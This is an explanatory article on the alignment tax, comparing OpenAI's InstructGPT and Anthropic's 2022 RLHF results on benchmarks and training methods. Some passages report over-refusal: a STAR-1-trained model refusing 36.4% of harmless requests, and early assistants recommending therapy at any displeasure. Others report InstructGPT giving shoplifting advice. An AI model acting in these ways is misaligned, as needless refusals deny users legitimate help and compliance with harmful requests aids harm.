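# Negative alignment tax claims at frontier AI labs: Anthropic, OpenAI and others compared

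## What an alignment tax is and what would count as a bonus

An alignment tax is what a developer loses by aligning an AI model rather than leaving it unaligned. Aligning a language model means getting it to do what people ask, tell the truth and avoid causing harm. The loss can be reduced ability or usefulness, or the extra time and computing that alignment takes. Sometimes alignment training makes a model more capable. The tax is then negative and is usually called an alignment bonus.

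Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In spring 2022, two companies published measurements on large language models that pointed in opposite directions. In March, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 retrained on human preferences, showed a tax on several public tests, and that a change to the training removed most of it. In April, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) applied much the same method and reported bonuses in the company's larger models. Whether the two results conflict depends on the models each group compared and the tests and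 prompts it used.

### From base model to assistant

Both companies started from a base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text. Such a model may be able to answer a question and still not do so. When Ouyang and colleagues showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam, though it did answer in about half of its attempts.

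Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest remedy. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead mark which of several model outputs they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

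In practice, "aligned" means whatever the contractors reward. InstructGPT learned mainly to follow instructions, and in most cases it followed harmful ones too. Anthropic collected a separate set of preferences about harm, so its models had more to learn, and one might expect them to lose more capability in training.

Developers measure ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A zero-shot test gives the model only the question, while a few-shot test first gives a few worked examples, which show a base model what kind of text should come next. A base model can fail a zero-shot question it has the knowledge to answer, because nothing in the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. Alignment training fixes this problem, so a zero-shot score can rise even if the model has learned nothing new about the subject. Bai and colleagues found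 their bonus in zero-shot tests and no change in few-shot ones.

### Measuring the tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a subtraction:

tax = score before alignment training − score after alignment training

Both scores come from the same set of general tests. A positive result is a tax and a negative result is a bonus.

Suppose a model scores 62 out of 100 on a reading test and 40 out of 100 on a mathematics test. After alignment training it scores 58 and 47. The tax on reading is 62 − 58 = 4 points. The tax on mathematics is 40 − 47 = −7 points, which is a bonus of 7. The average rises from 51 to 52.5, so a developer who reports the average will report a bonus of 1.5 points. But if the benchmarks include three reading tests for every mathematics test, and the model gets these same reading scores on all three, the average falls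 from 56.5 to 55.25 and the same training shows a tax of 1.25 points.

Differences of this kind occur in real models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) examined a form of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Performance stayed within five points of its earlier level on an extraction task, fell slightly on a task involving JSON (a format for structured data), and fell sharply on a routing task. The scoring method also mattered, because only one that allowed for measurement artefacts avoided a false finding of collapse. These tasks were narrow and the result may not carry over to safety training, but it shows that a single average can hide large differences between tasks.

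The choice of the "before" model needs as much care as the choice of tests. Sun and colleagues define the tax relative to the pretrained model, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which concerns models that reason at length before answering, likewise starts from a finished reasoning model that has not yet had the safety training under study. It also sets the tax to zero if the reasoning score stays the same or rises, so its measure cannot show a bonus.

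A comparison that begins with a base model therefore includes all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and most people would expect much of that training to make the model more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from September 2024, offers GPT-4 as evidence because it is both more useful and more aligned than its base model. One commenter replied that teaching the model to answer questions made it more useful and arguably more dangerous, while teaching it to decline dangerous questions made it safer and slightly less useful. On this view, the large gain in usefulness from the first hides a small tax from the second. The objection seems right about measurement, because comparing scores before and after training can't separate the two effects.

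The size of an alignment tax also depends on how much alignment the training achieved. Very light safety training might leave every benchmark score intact because it changed hardly anything. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) addresses this by fixing the safety level first. He chooses a test of some risk and a tolerated failure rate, brings the model from a stated starting point down to that rate, and then measures the ability lost. Few of the published claims include a fixed target like this, which makes it hard to compare a small tax at one company with a small bonus at another.

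Whether an intervention imposes an alignment tax can also depend on the model's size. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) ran an early and unusually clean comparison at Anthropic. Without retraining the models, they tested them with and without a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. Small models generally did worse at language and coding tasks with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while large models did about equally well either way.

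### Pareto improvements and the choice of axes

Some developers make their case with two scores at once. A change is a Pareto improvement, a term from economics, if it makes at least one measured quantity better and none of the others worse. For example, a chatbot might refuse 80% of harmful requests and answer 90% of harmless ones. If it refuses 88% and answers 93% after new training, the change is a Pareto improvement on those two measures. But if its mathematics score also fell from 70 to 66, the change is no longer a Pareto improvement once mathematics is included.

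In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI claimed a Pareto improvement for its reasoning model o1. OpenAI had taught the model the text of its safety rules and trained it to reason over them before answering. The paper's chart plots results on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training, against results on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that an over-cautious model tends to refuse. Neither benchmark measures general skill, so the chart cannot show whether the safety training made o1 better or worse at mathematics or programming.

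Leaving out one measurement can change whether a safety method appears to carry a tax. Fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of safety training examples for reasoning models, lowers reasoning scores by only about 1% on average, so the tax seems almost zero when only safety and reasoning are measured. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also reports how often one model with 7 billion parameters refused harmless requests from XSTest. The original model refused 1.6% of them, and the version trained on STAR-1 refused 36.4%. Anyone who wanted to use that model would count this as a substantial tax, but reasoning scores don't capture it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, argues for measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness on tasks together, because existing studies each capture a different part of the trade-off.

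### Three claims that need different evidence

Developers who say that safety training costs nothing, or even helps, may be making a capability claim, a refusal claim or a transfer claim.

A capability claim is a claim that alignment training maintains or raises a model's scores on capability tests. This is the claim that the subtraction above can check. The check requires zero-shot and few-shot scores from the same model before and after the training, on the same tests with the same prompts. Comparing two products from different years doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the newer one usually also differs in its data, its size and much else.

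A refusal claim is the claim that a method reduces both harmful answers and needless refusals. It can be true even if the model has become worse at other tasks, such as mathematics. The evidence has to cover both under-refusal (complying with a harmful request) and over-refusal (declining a harmless one), because a model that declines everything never gives a harmful answer. It also has to come from a matched comparison, an experiment in which two models differ only in the safety training under study. Otherwise, one model may do better because it is more capable, and so better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

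A transfer claim is that alignment training in one area improves conduct in areas it did not cover, so it has to be tested in areas the developer left out of the training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations, and for one experiment they removed every conversation about health or science. The model still improved on health tests that used physicians' marking schemes. Their baseline models had the same starting point and the same amount of computing for reinforcement learning, which rules out the explanation that any extra training would have worked as well.

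Transfer can also fail, and tests that resemble the training data will not reveal the failure. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* added documents about aligned or misaligned AI between pretraining and the final training. The misaligned documents worsened the model's conduct in settings close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made no substantial difference. Even when transfer succeeds, the gain is in conduct, and a separate test is needed to show whether the model's skills improved or declined.

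### Why developers care about the cost

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a technique with a high alignment tax "might not see adoption", and they worried that a tax would push people towards models that are more capable but unaligned. Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, explained the commercial reasoning in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If several companies have base models of about equal ability, customers who care about a particular skill will choose the company whose alignment training damaged that skill least. He thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market. His example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Both competitors were adopted more widely, though Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways.

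According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry, Christiano's two approaches are to persuade companies and governments to accept the tax, or to reduce it. The entry treats a tax of zero as the best case, since nobody would then have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. A bonus would be a tax below zero, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that even developers with no interest in safety would have to adopt a method that offered one to keep up with their competitors.

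Leike's definition of the tax is wider than a fall in test scores. He adds the cost of development and the delay before a model can go on sale, and he suggests putting lost performance into the same terms by asking how much extra computing would win it back. If the aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match its old score, it needs twice the computing, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the extra computing comes to 30%. (Leike gives 40%, apparently counting the first answer as extra.)

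Aligning InstructGPT took moderate amounts of computing, money and time. The training runs for the largest version used under 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Leike's rough guess for the whole effort, including staff and contractors, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The work took about nine months, which OpenAI later cut to three, and better benchmark scores don't recover that time. But OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. If the measure is what users prefer, OpenAI had found a very large bonus as well as the tax it reported in March 2022.

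## InstructGPT's measured tax and the pretraining mix

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), reported an "alignment tax" on some academic tests and described a remedy. The research paper followed in March with the scores. Although GPT-3 is long obsolete, the paper is still useful because its results for each stage of training, at three model sizes, show where the losses arose and which of them the remedy removed.

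### The three training steps

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, each starting from a pretrained GPT-3 model of the same size.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' written answers. For the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on every pair of outputs in a ranking (nine outputs make 36 pairs). For each pair, the training reduced this loss:

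loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the output the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other output and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the preferred output scores 2 points higher, the reward model in effect gives a probability of σ(2), or about 88%, that a contractor would choose it. The loss is larger when the scores disagree with the contractor's choice. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three sizes of InstructGPT, partly because training was unstable with a larger one.

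The third step was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much any one update can change the model. In each of OpenAI's 256,000 episodes, the model wrote a response to a customer's prompt and the reward model scored it.

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen few-shot prompt to make it follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% vs. 41%) on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only the supplied text.

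### Losses on public tests

OpenAI then compared the models on public datasets and found losses on four in particular. SQuADv2 contains questions about short passages, including some questions that the passage does not answer. DROP's questions are also about a passage but require counting, comparing or arithmetic. The third test has 1,500 French sentences to translate into English. These three are scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the words of the output match a reference answer. The fourth, HellaSwag, gives the start of a description and several possible endings, and the score is the percentage of times the model picks the most plausible one.

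The paper's appendix gives the following scores. "RL only" is the model after ordinary reinforcement learning, and "with mix" is the model trained with OpenAI's pretraining mix.

| Test | Parameters | GPT-3, zero-shot | RL only, zero-shot | With mix, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | RL only, few-shot | With mix, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 1.3B | 52.0 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
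| SQuADv2 | 6B | 58.7 | 47.4 | 47.2 | 62.3 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| SQuADv2 | 175B | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 1.3B | 17.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP | 6B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 30.1 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| DROP | 175B | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 1.3B | 30.7 | 19.9 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| French to English | 6B | 35.0 | 25.2 | 30.4 | 35.5 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
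| French to English | 175B | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 1.3B | 54.9 | 50.7 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| HellaSwag | 6B | 67.3 | 64.6 | 69.0 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 69.4 |
| HellaSwag | 175B | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The tax was largest in the largest model on SQuADv2, DROP and translation; only HellaSwag showed no such pattern. Training without the pretraining mix lowered zero-shot SQuADv2 scores by about 7 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11 at 6 billion and 21 at 175 billion, and DROP scores by about 3, 8 and 14 points. After this training, the largest model scored lower on zero-shot SQuADv2 than the smallest one, although it had more than 130 times as many parameters. A month later, Anthropic reported the opposite trend with size, using different tests and training data.

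Less thorough tuning may explain some of the extra loss at 175 billion parameters. Because of the cost, OpenAI tried only two learning rates (the size of each training step) for that model, but searched more widely when tuning the smaller ones.

Some of the zero-shot loss may also come from the form of the answers. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its nine words match, so it gets about half marks. Worked examples in the prompt would show the model that it should give a short answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the 175-billion-parameter model scored about 12 points below GPT-3 on zero-shot DROP but slightly above it on few-shot, which fits this explanation well.

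The losses after reinforcement learning are harder to explain this way. Even with worked examples, the largest model lost about 18 points on SQuADv2, 13 on translation and 7 on DROP. The training probably damaged the skills themselves, or at least the model's ability to use them when the prompt made the task clear.

The same appendix also reports some bonuses. On RTE, which tests whether a conclusion follows from a passage, the largest model's zero-shot score rose from 56% to 70% after reinforcement learning alone, and its few-shot score rose from 61% to 71%. RTE has only 277 yes-or-no questions, so these figures are less certain than those for SQuADv2 and DROP, which have about 10,000 questions each. Zero-shot scores for judging whether a film review is positive also rose by about 2 points, but scores fell on a test of questions within a conversation and on one about what pronouns refer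 to. Without the pretraining mix, InstructGPT had a tax on most of these tests and a bonus on a few.

OpenAI attributed the tax to training only on customers' tasks. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% for classification or answering questions. Academic tests focus more on classification and question answering because software can mark the answers easily. Over 96% of the training data was in English, which may help explain the fall in translation scores.

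### The combined objective

If a model loses old skills because it practises only new tasks, an obvious remedy is to let it keep practising on the old material. OpenAI did this by adding a term to the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to maximize:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

The first E is an average over customers' prompts x and the model's responses y, and the second is an average over passages z from the text used to pretrain GPT-3. The model in training is π_RL, and π_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning. Each π gives the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text.

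The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the response.

The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert describes it as a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which here is the supervised model. Suppose the model in training is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain response as the supervised model was. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, and OpenAI set β to 0.02, so the response loses about 0.14 points of reward. Some penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and a model that drifts too far can find outputs that the reward model scores highly but people don't prefer. Contractors gave the best ratings to models trained with β at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings to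 those trained with β at 0 or 2.

The third term is the pretraining mix. It rewards the model for assigning a high probability to ordinary text, as pretraining does. For each episode of reinforcement learning, OpenAI drew eight passages at random from GPT-3's training data, or about two million over the whole run. It set γ, the weight on this term, to 27.8. The term and the reward based on contractors' preferences are on different scales, so this does not mean that old text mattered 28 times as much as those preferences. The model labelled "RL only" in the table, which OpenAI calls PPO, had γ set to 0. OpenAI calls the version with the mix PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to that version.

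A toy example shows how the third term can protect an old skill. Suppose the pretraining text includes a French sentence followed by its English translation, and the model gives the correct translation a probability of 0.6. No customer ever asks for a translation. Training could now turn the model into either of two versions:

- Version A gains 1.0 points of reward on customers' prompts, but its probability for the correct translation falls to 0.3.
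- Version B gains 0.9 points, and its probability for the correct translation falls only to 0.58.

Suppose also that both versions have drifted equally far from the supervised model in their answers to customers, with an average log ratio of 10. The KL penalty for each is then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Without the mix, A scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and B scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Training favours A, and the model loses much of its ability to translate.

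With the pretraining term added, and γ set to 1 for simplicity, A scores 0.8 + log 0.3, or about −0.40, and B scores 0.7 + log 0.58, or about 0.16. Training now favours B. The original model would score log 0.6, or about −0.51, so B also improves on it. B gives the contractors nearly all of the improvement they wanted and preserves the translation skill.

### Why a stronger KL penalty worked less well

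The simpler fix of raising β to hold the model closer to its starting point fails in the toy example. If β rises to 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 for both versions, and A still scores higher, at 0.5 to B's 0.4. If β rises to 0.2, the penalty is 2.0 for both, which is more than either gains, so the best choice is to leave the model unchanged. No value of β makes B score higher than A, because the penalty depends only on answers to customers' prompts, and those prompts never use the damaged skill.

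OpenAI tried this on the model with 1.3 billion parameters, measuring drift from GPT-3 itself and raising β as far as 2.0, 100 times the usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining mix, any γ of 20 or more recovered the losses on those two tests at this size, with little loss of reward. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data was critical to keeping the old abilities.

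### What the mix recovered

The pretraining mix worked best in few-shot tests. For the largest model, it eliminated the loss of about 18 points on SQuADv2 and cut the losses on DROP from about 7 points to 2 and on translation from 13 to 3. HellaSwag went from 3 points below GPT-3 to 3 points above. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the mix reduced the losses on all the datasets, but that performance on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation still lagged behind GPT-3.

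The zero-shot scores are less encouraging. The largest model still lost 4 to 5 points each on SQuADv2 and translation, and 12 points on DROP, where the mix recovered only about 2. In the two smaller models, the mix did not meaningfully improve zero-shot SQuADv2 or DROP scores, and the middle-sized model's DROP score fell further. This makes sense if much of the zero-shot loss came from answers in the wrong form, because training on ordinary web text would not teach a model to answer in three words.

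InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but this is weak evidence for an alignment bonus. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the score at every model size, and the gain appeared only when OpenAI added more pretraining text. HellaSwag tests which ending the model assigns the highest probability, which is close to the pretraining objective. To credit the gain to alignment, OpenAI would have needed to compare InstructGPT with a GPT-3 trained on the same two million extra passages but given no alignment training.

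The mix also seems to have slowed the performance losses without stopping them. OpenAI trained the smallest model with the mix for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, and repeated the run with three random seeds. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and gradually fell slightly below them. Whether a developer reported a small bonus or a small tax on those tests could therefore have depended on when training stopped.

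Mixing pretraining text into the training can preserve a model's faults as well as its skills. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In human ratings, InstructGPT models were generally more truthful than GPT-3, but the smallest model trained with the mix was slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. An automatic scorer rated 52% of the smallest model's answers both true and informative without the mix, and 29% with it. For the largest model, the share fell from 75% to 69%. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic scores overstated the gains from reinforcement learning, so the true differences may be smaller. The contractors' overall preferences hardly changed with the mix, which suggests that they either didn't notice such differences or didn't give them much weight.

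### Computing cost and the "low-tax" verdict

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and its reinforcement learning with the pretraining mix took 60, about 1.6% of the compute used for pretraining.

The pretraining mix accounted for much of that. Using eight passages per episode doubled the training time compared with using none. With only four, the model often got steadily worse at predicting ordinary text as training continued. Early experiments with 32 suggested that people might rate the results more highly, but training took several times as long, so OpenAI settled on eight. The company had in effect accepted more computation in return for a smaller loss of ability, and the extra computation was small compared with what GPT-3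 had required.

InstructGPT also took people's time, including about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022). In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike argued that most of the development cost does not depend on model size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort. On that view, the development tax shrinks as a share of the total as models grow.

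Ouyang and colleagues called the results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". That phrase is gone from the main text of the version published later in 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, though it still reports that the team removed most of the losses. In its January announcement, OpenAI had gone further, saying that "we don't have to compromise on GPT‑3's capabilities", as measured by academic tests. That was too strong, because the largest model's zero-shot DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.2 even with the pretraining mix. "Low-tax" is a fair description of the few-shot results and of the amount of computing required. OpenAI also said in the announcement that the models customers were using had been trained slightly differently, so the published scores may not describe them exactly.

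It is unclear how much these losses mattered to customers. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic tasks. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, so training on academic tasks evidently did not produce the answers they wanted. However, in August 2022, OpenAI reported that some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the pretrained models, which the company had not realized from its benchmark results.

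Developers have since adapted the pretraining mix, but not always in a form that would protect the same skills. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) includes a similar term but calculates it on the supervised fine-tuning data, because the original pretraining data was unavailable. This term helps preserve what the model learned from demonstrations, but it may do little for translation or arithmetic that the demonstrations didn't cover. Mixing in real pretraining data still looks promising. Kotha and Liang, in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), found that it greatly reduced forgetting, measured by how well a model still predicted general web text. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), their work also showed that old data can help a model learn the new task, at best by about as much as doubling the new data would. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human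 Feedback*, presents OpenAI's version as one of several ways to keep training stable and does not claim that it will work in every setup.

### Helpfulness came first

OpenAI did not train the model to refuse harmful requests, so refusal training caused none of this tax. During training, contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when they judged the finished models.

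When OpenAI asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of other questions, while InstructGPT gave advice. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction. When prompted to use biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3.

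The losses on reading and translation therefore came from training a model to be helpful to OpenAI's customers, and they do not measure how harmlessness training would have affected performance. Ouyang and colleagues left refusals to later work and warned that training a model to refuse could also make it refuse too often.

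## Anthropic's reported bonus and its position since

In its April 2022 experiment, Anthropic trained models to avoid harm, which OpenAI had not done, as well as to be helpful. Bai and colleagues asked whether this training made the models less capable, and their answer for large models was "an almost-categorical no". Small models did lose ability, while large ones improved modestly on tests without worked examples. Most of the evidence suggests that the training made existing skills easier to use and taught few new ones.

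### Separate data for helpfulness and harm

Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with its models. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic used these choices to train preference models, its name for reward models, and counted the more harmful reply as the worse one. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

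Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in training. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on helpfulness. Some early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team attributed the problem to its data. Models could score well on harmful prompts by flatly refusing, and because workers always picked the worse reply, the data included few good responses to harmful requests. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed this.

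Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted less in larger preference models. When the team raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

Anthropic trained assistants in seven sizes across the same range, each roughly four times as large as the one before. It first applied a step called context distillation to each of them. Anthropic ran the 52-billion-parameter base model on many texts, each preceded by a long prompt containing sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant, and recorded which words the model predicted. It then trained every model to make the same predictions without the prompt. Each resulting model behaves much like a base model that always has the prompt in front of it.

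Reinforcement learning followed, with the same algorithm that OpenAI used and this reward:

total reward = preference model's score − 0.001 × KL divergence from the starting model

The divergence was typically below 100, so Anthropic's penalty was usually under 0.1 points. When two replies differ by 0.1 points, the preference model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time, barely more than chance. Anthropic's team thought the penalty might be unnecessary. OpenAI's penalty was 20 times as strong, and OpenAI still had to mix in pretraining text to preserve the model's existing skills. Anthropic used no pretraining text in its reinforcement learning.

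### Losses in small models and gains in large ones

Bai and colleagues compared the finished models with plain language models on seven tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, including some in university-level algebra. OpenBookQA and the easy and challenging versions of ARC are multiple-choice science tests. HellaSwag is the test of plausible endings that OpenAI also used. In Lambada, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions without answer options, such as which musical featured a certain song.

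In zero-shot tests, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters outperformed the same models without alignment training on everything except TriviaQA. Smaller models lost performance, which the paper describes as "severe" alignment taxes. With worked examples in the prompt, the two largest models did about as well as before the training. The paper presents these scores in graphs without a table of values, so the exact size of the gains is hard to state, but the team described them as modest. The abstract's claim that alignment training improves performance on almost all of the language tests is true of the large models' zero-shot results but not their few-shot results.

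The paper puts the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters, but Anthropic tested no models between roughly 3 billion and 13 billion, so the change could have come anywhere in that range. The question format also affected the pattern. Anthropic listed the possible answers in the prompt for most of the multiple-choice tests, which tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. Some scores therefore rose suddenly as models grew, which the team called arguably misleading.

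Some of the alignment tax on small models may come from using training data made for large ones. Almost all the replies that crowdworkers compared came from models with 52 billion parameters, so the preference models were trained on little text written by small models. The team noted that this might have mattered, and it also found small models harder to train stably.

Bai and colleagues did not explain the TriviaQA result, but they did warn that reinforcement learning narrows the range of things a model is likely to write, so on rigidly formatted tests it may rarely produce any of the valid answers. This could explain the decline, much as answers in the wrong form may explain part of InstructGPT's loss on DROP. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rank the right option highest, so a change in style affects its score less.

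These tests do not measure another drawback of the training. Anthropic's code models with RLHF were worse than those without it at predicting both good and bad answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, but they were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. Anthropic attributed the decline to training for something other than predicting text. OpenAI's pretraining mix was meant to prevent this kind of decline.

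### Better Python from training without code

Anthropic also tested whether alignment training would damage a specialized skill. It took models it had already fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub and gave them the same RLHF as the others, based on ordinary conversations with hardly any code. It then tested them on HumanEval, in which a model completes a Python function given its first line and a description of what it should do, and software runs the result to see if it works.

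The small models got worse at this and the large ones got better, as in the other tests. The team left out the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable. For the largest model, the team also measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It tried ten combinations of sampling settings and kept the best score for each version of the model. The version with RLHF led at every value of k up to 100.

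Pass@k can help to separate a new skill from a more reliable one. Suppose a code model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts before RLHF and in 20% afterwards. With one attempt each, the trained version has a large lead. With 100 attempts, the original version has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, of finding a solution, so the lead almost disappears. A lead that persists at 100 attempts has to come from problems that the original version almost never solves.

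The original code model could evidently already solve the additional HumanEval problems when given a suitable prompt, so the result isn't good evidence that RLHF taught it a new skill. Anthropic gave that model a prompt with a few short conversations and a couple of coding examples, and no further training. For many values of k, this raised its scores by more than RLHF had.

Anthropic's RLHF models also wrote no better code than the models they started from when the prompt already contained bugs. Models tend to write worse code after such prompts because they continue the text in the same style. One might expect an aligned model to do well here, since a helpful assistant should try to write correct code anyway.

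### Whether the training only draws out existing skill

The main objection to Anthropic's bonus is based on the difference between its zero-shot and few-shot results. If alignment training raises the score only when the prompt has no worked examples, it probably had the same effect as adding examples, without adding to the model's knowledge.

One can measure how much of that job the training has done:

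share of gap closed = (aligned zero-shot − base zero-shot) ÷ (base few-shot − base zero-shot)

Suppose a base model scores 50 with no examples (zero-shot) and 60 with several (few-shot), and the aligned model scores 54 and 60. The aligned model has a bonus of 4 points zero-shot and none few-shot. Its training has closed 40% of the 10-point gap between the base model's two scores. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Bai and colleagues reported closing a bit less than half of the gap. They argued that a model that really followed instructions should close it completely, since an explanation ought to be as good as a set of examples. They said their models were very far from that.

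Their account of the training process also supports the objection. They found that the preference model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of the training:

gain in reward ∝ √(KL divergence)

One would expect this from small adjustments to an existing model. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the model has not changed, so for a small change of size s it grows in proportion to s². The reward has no such minimum at the starting point, because nobody had trained the starting model to maximize it, so it grows in proportion to s. Doubling the gain in reward therefore requires four times the divergence.

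The team suggested that this relationship might mark the phase in which training focuses a model on some of its existing behaviours rather than teaching it new ones. If so, most of Anthropic's RLHF taught the model nothing new, but the team called the question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

A simpler comparison leads to a similar conclusion. Anthropic had a context-distilled model write 64 replies to each prompt and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Crowdworkers' ratings suggested that the best RLHF models were about as helpful as this method, or somewhat more helpful. The team cautioned that the comparison was very rough because the models came from different stages of the project. Still, it suggests that the model without RLHF could often write a reply about as good as an RLHF model's, and only needed the preference model to select it.

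### Why usable skill may be enough

A skill that a model shows only when the prompt includes examples has little practical use, because most people type a question without first writing five examples of the kind of answer they want. Bai and colleagues made this point when they argued that aligned models are more user-friendly than raw ones and that developers therefore have little reason to release a model without alignment training. The zero-shot score is the relevant one for that decision.

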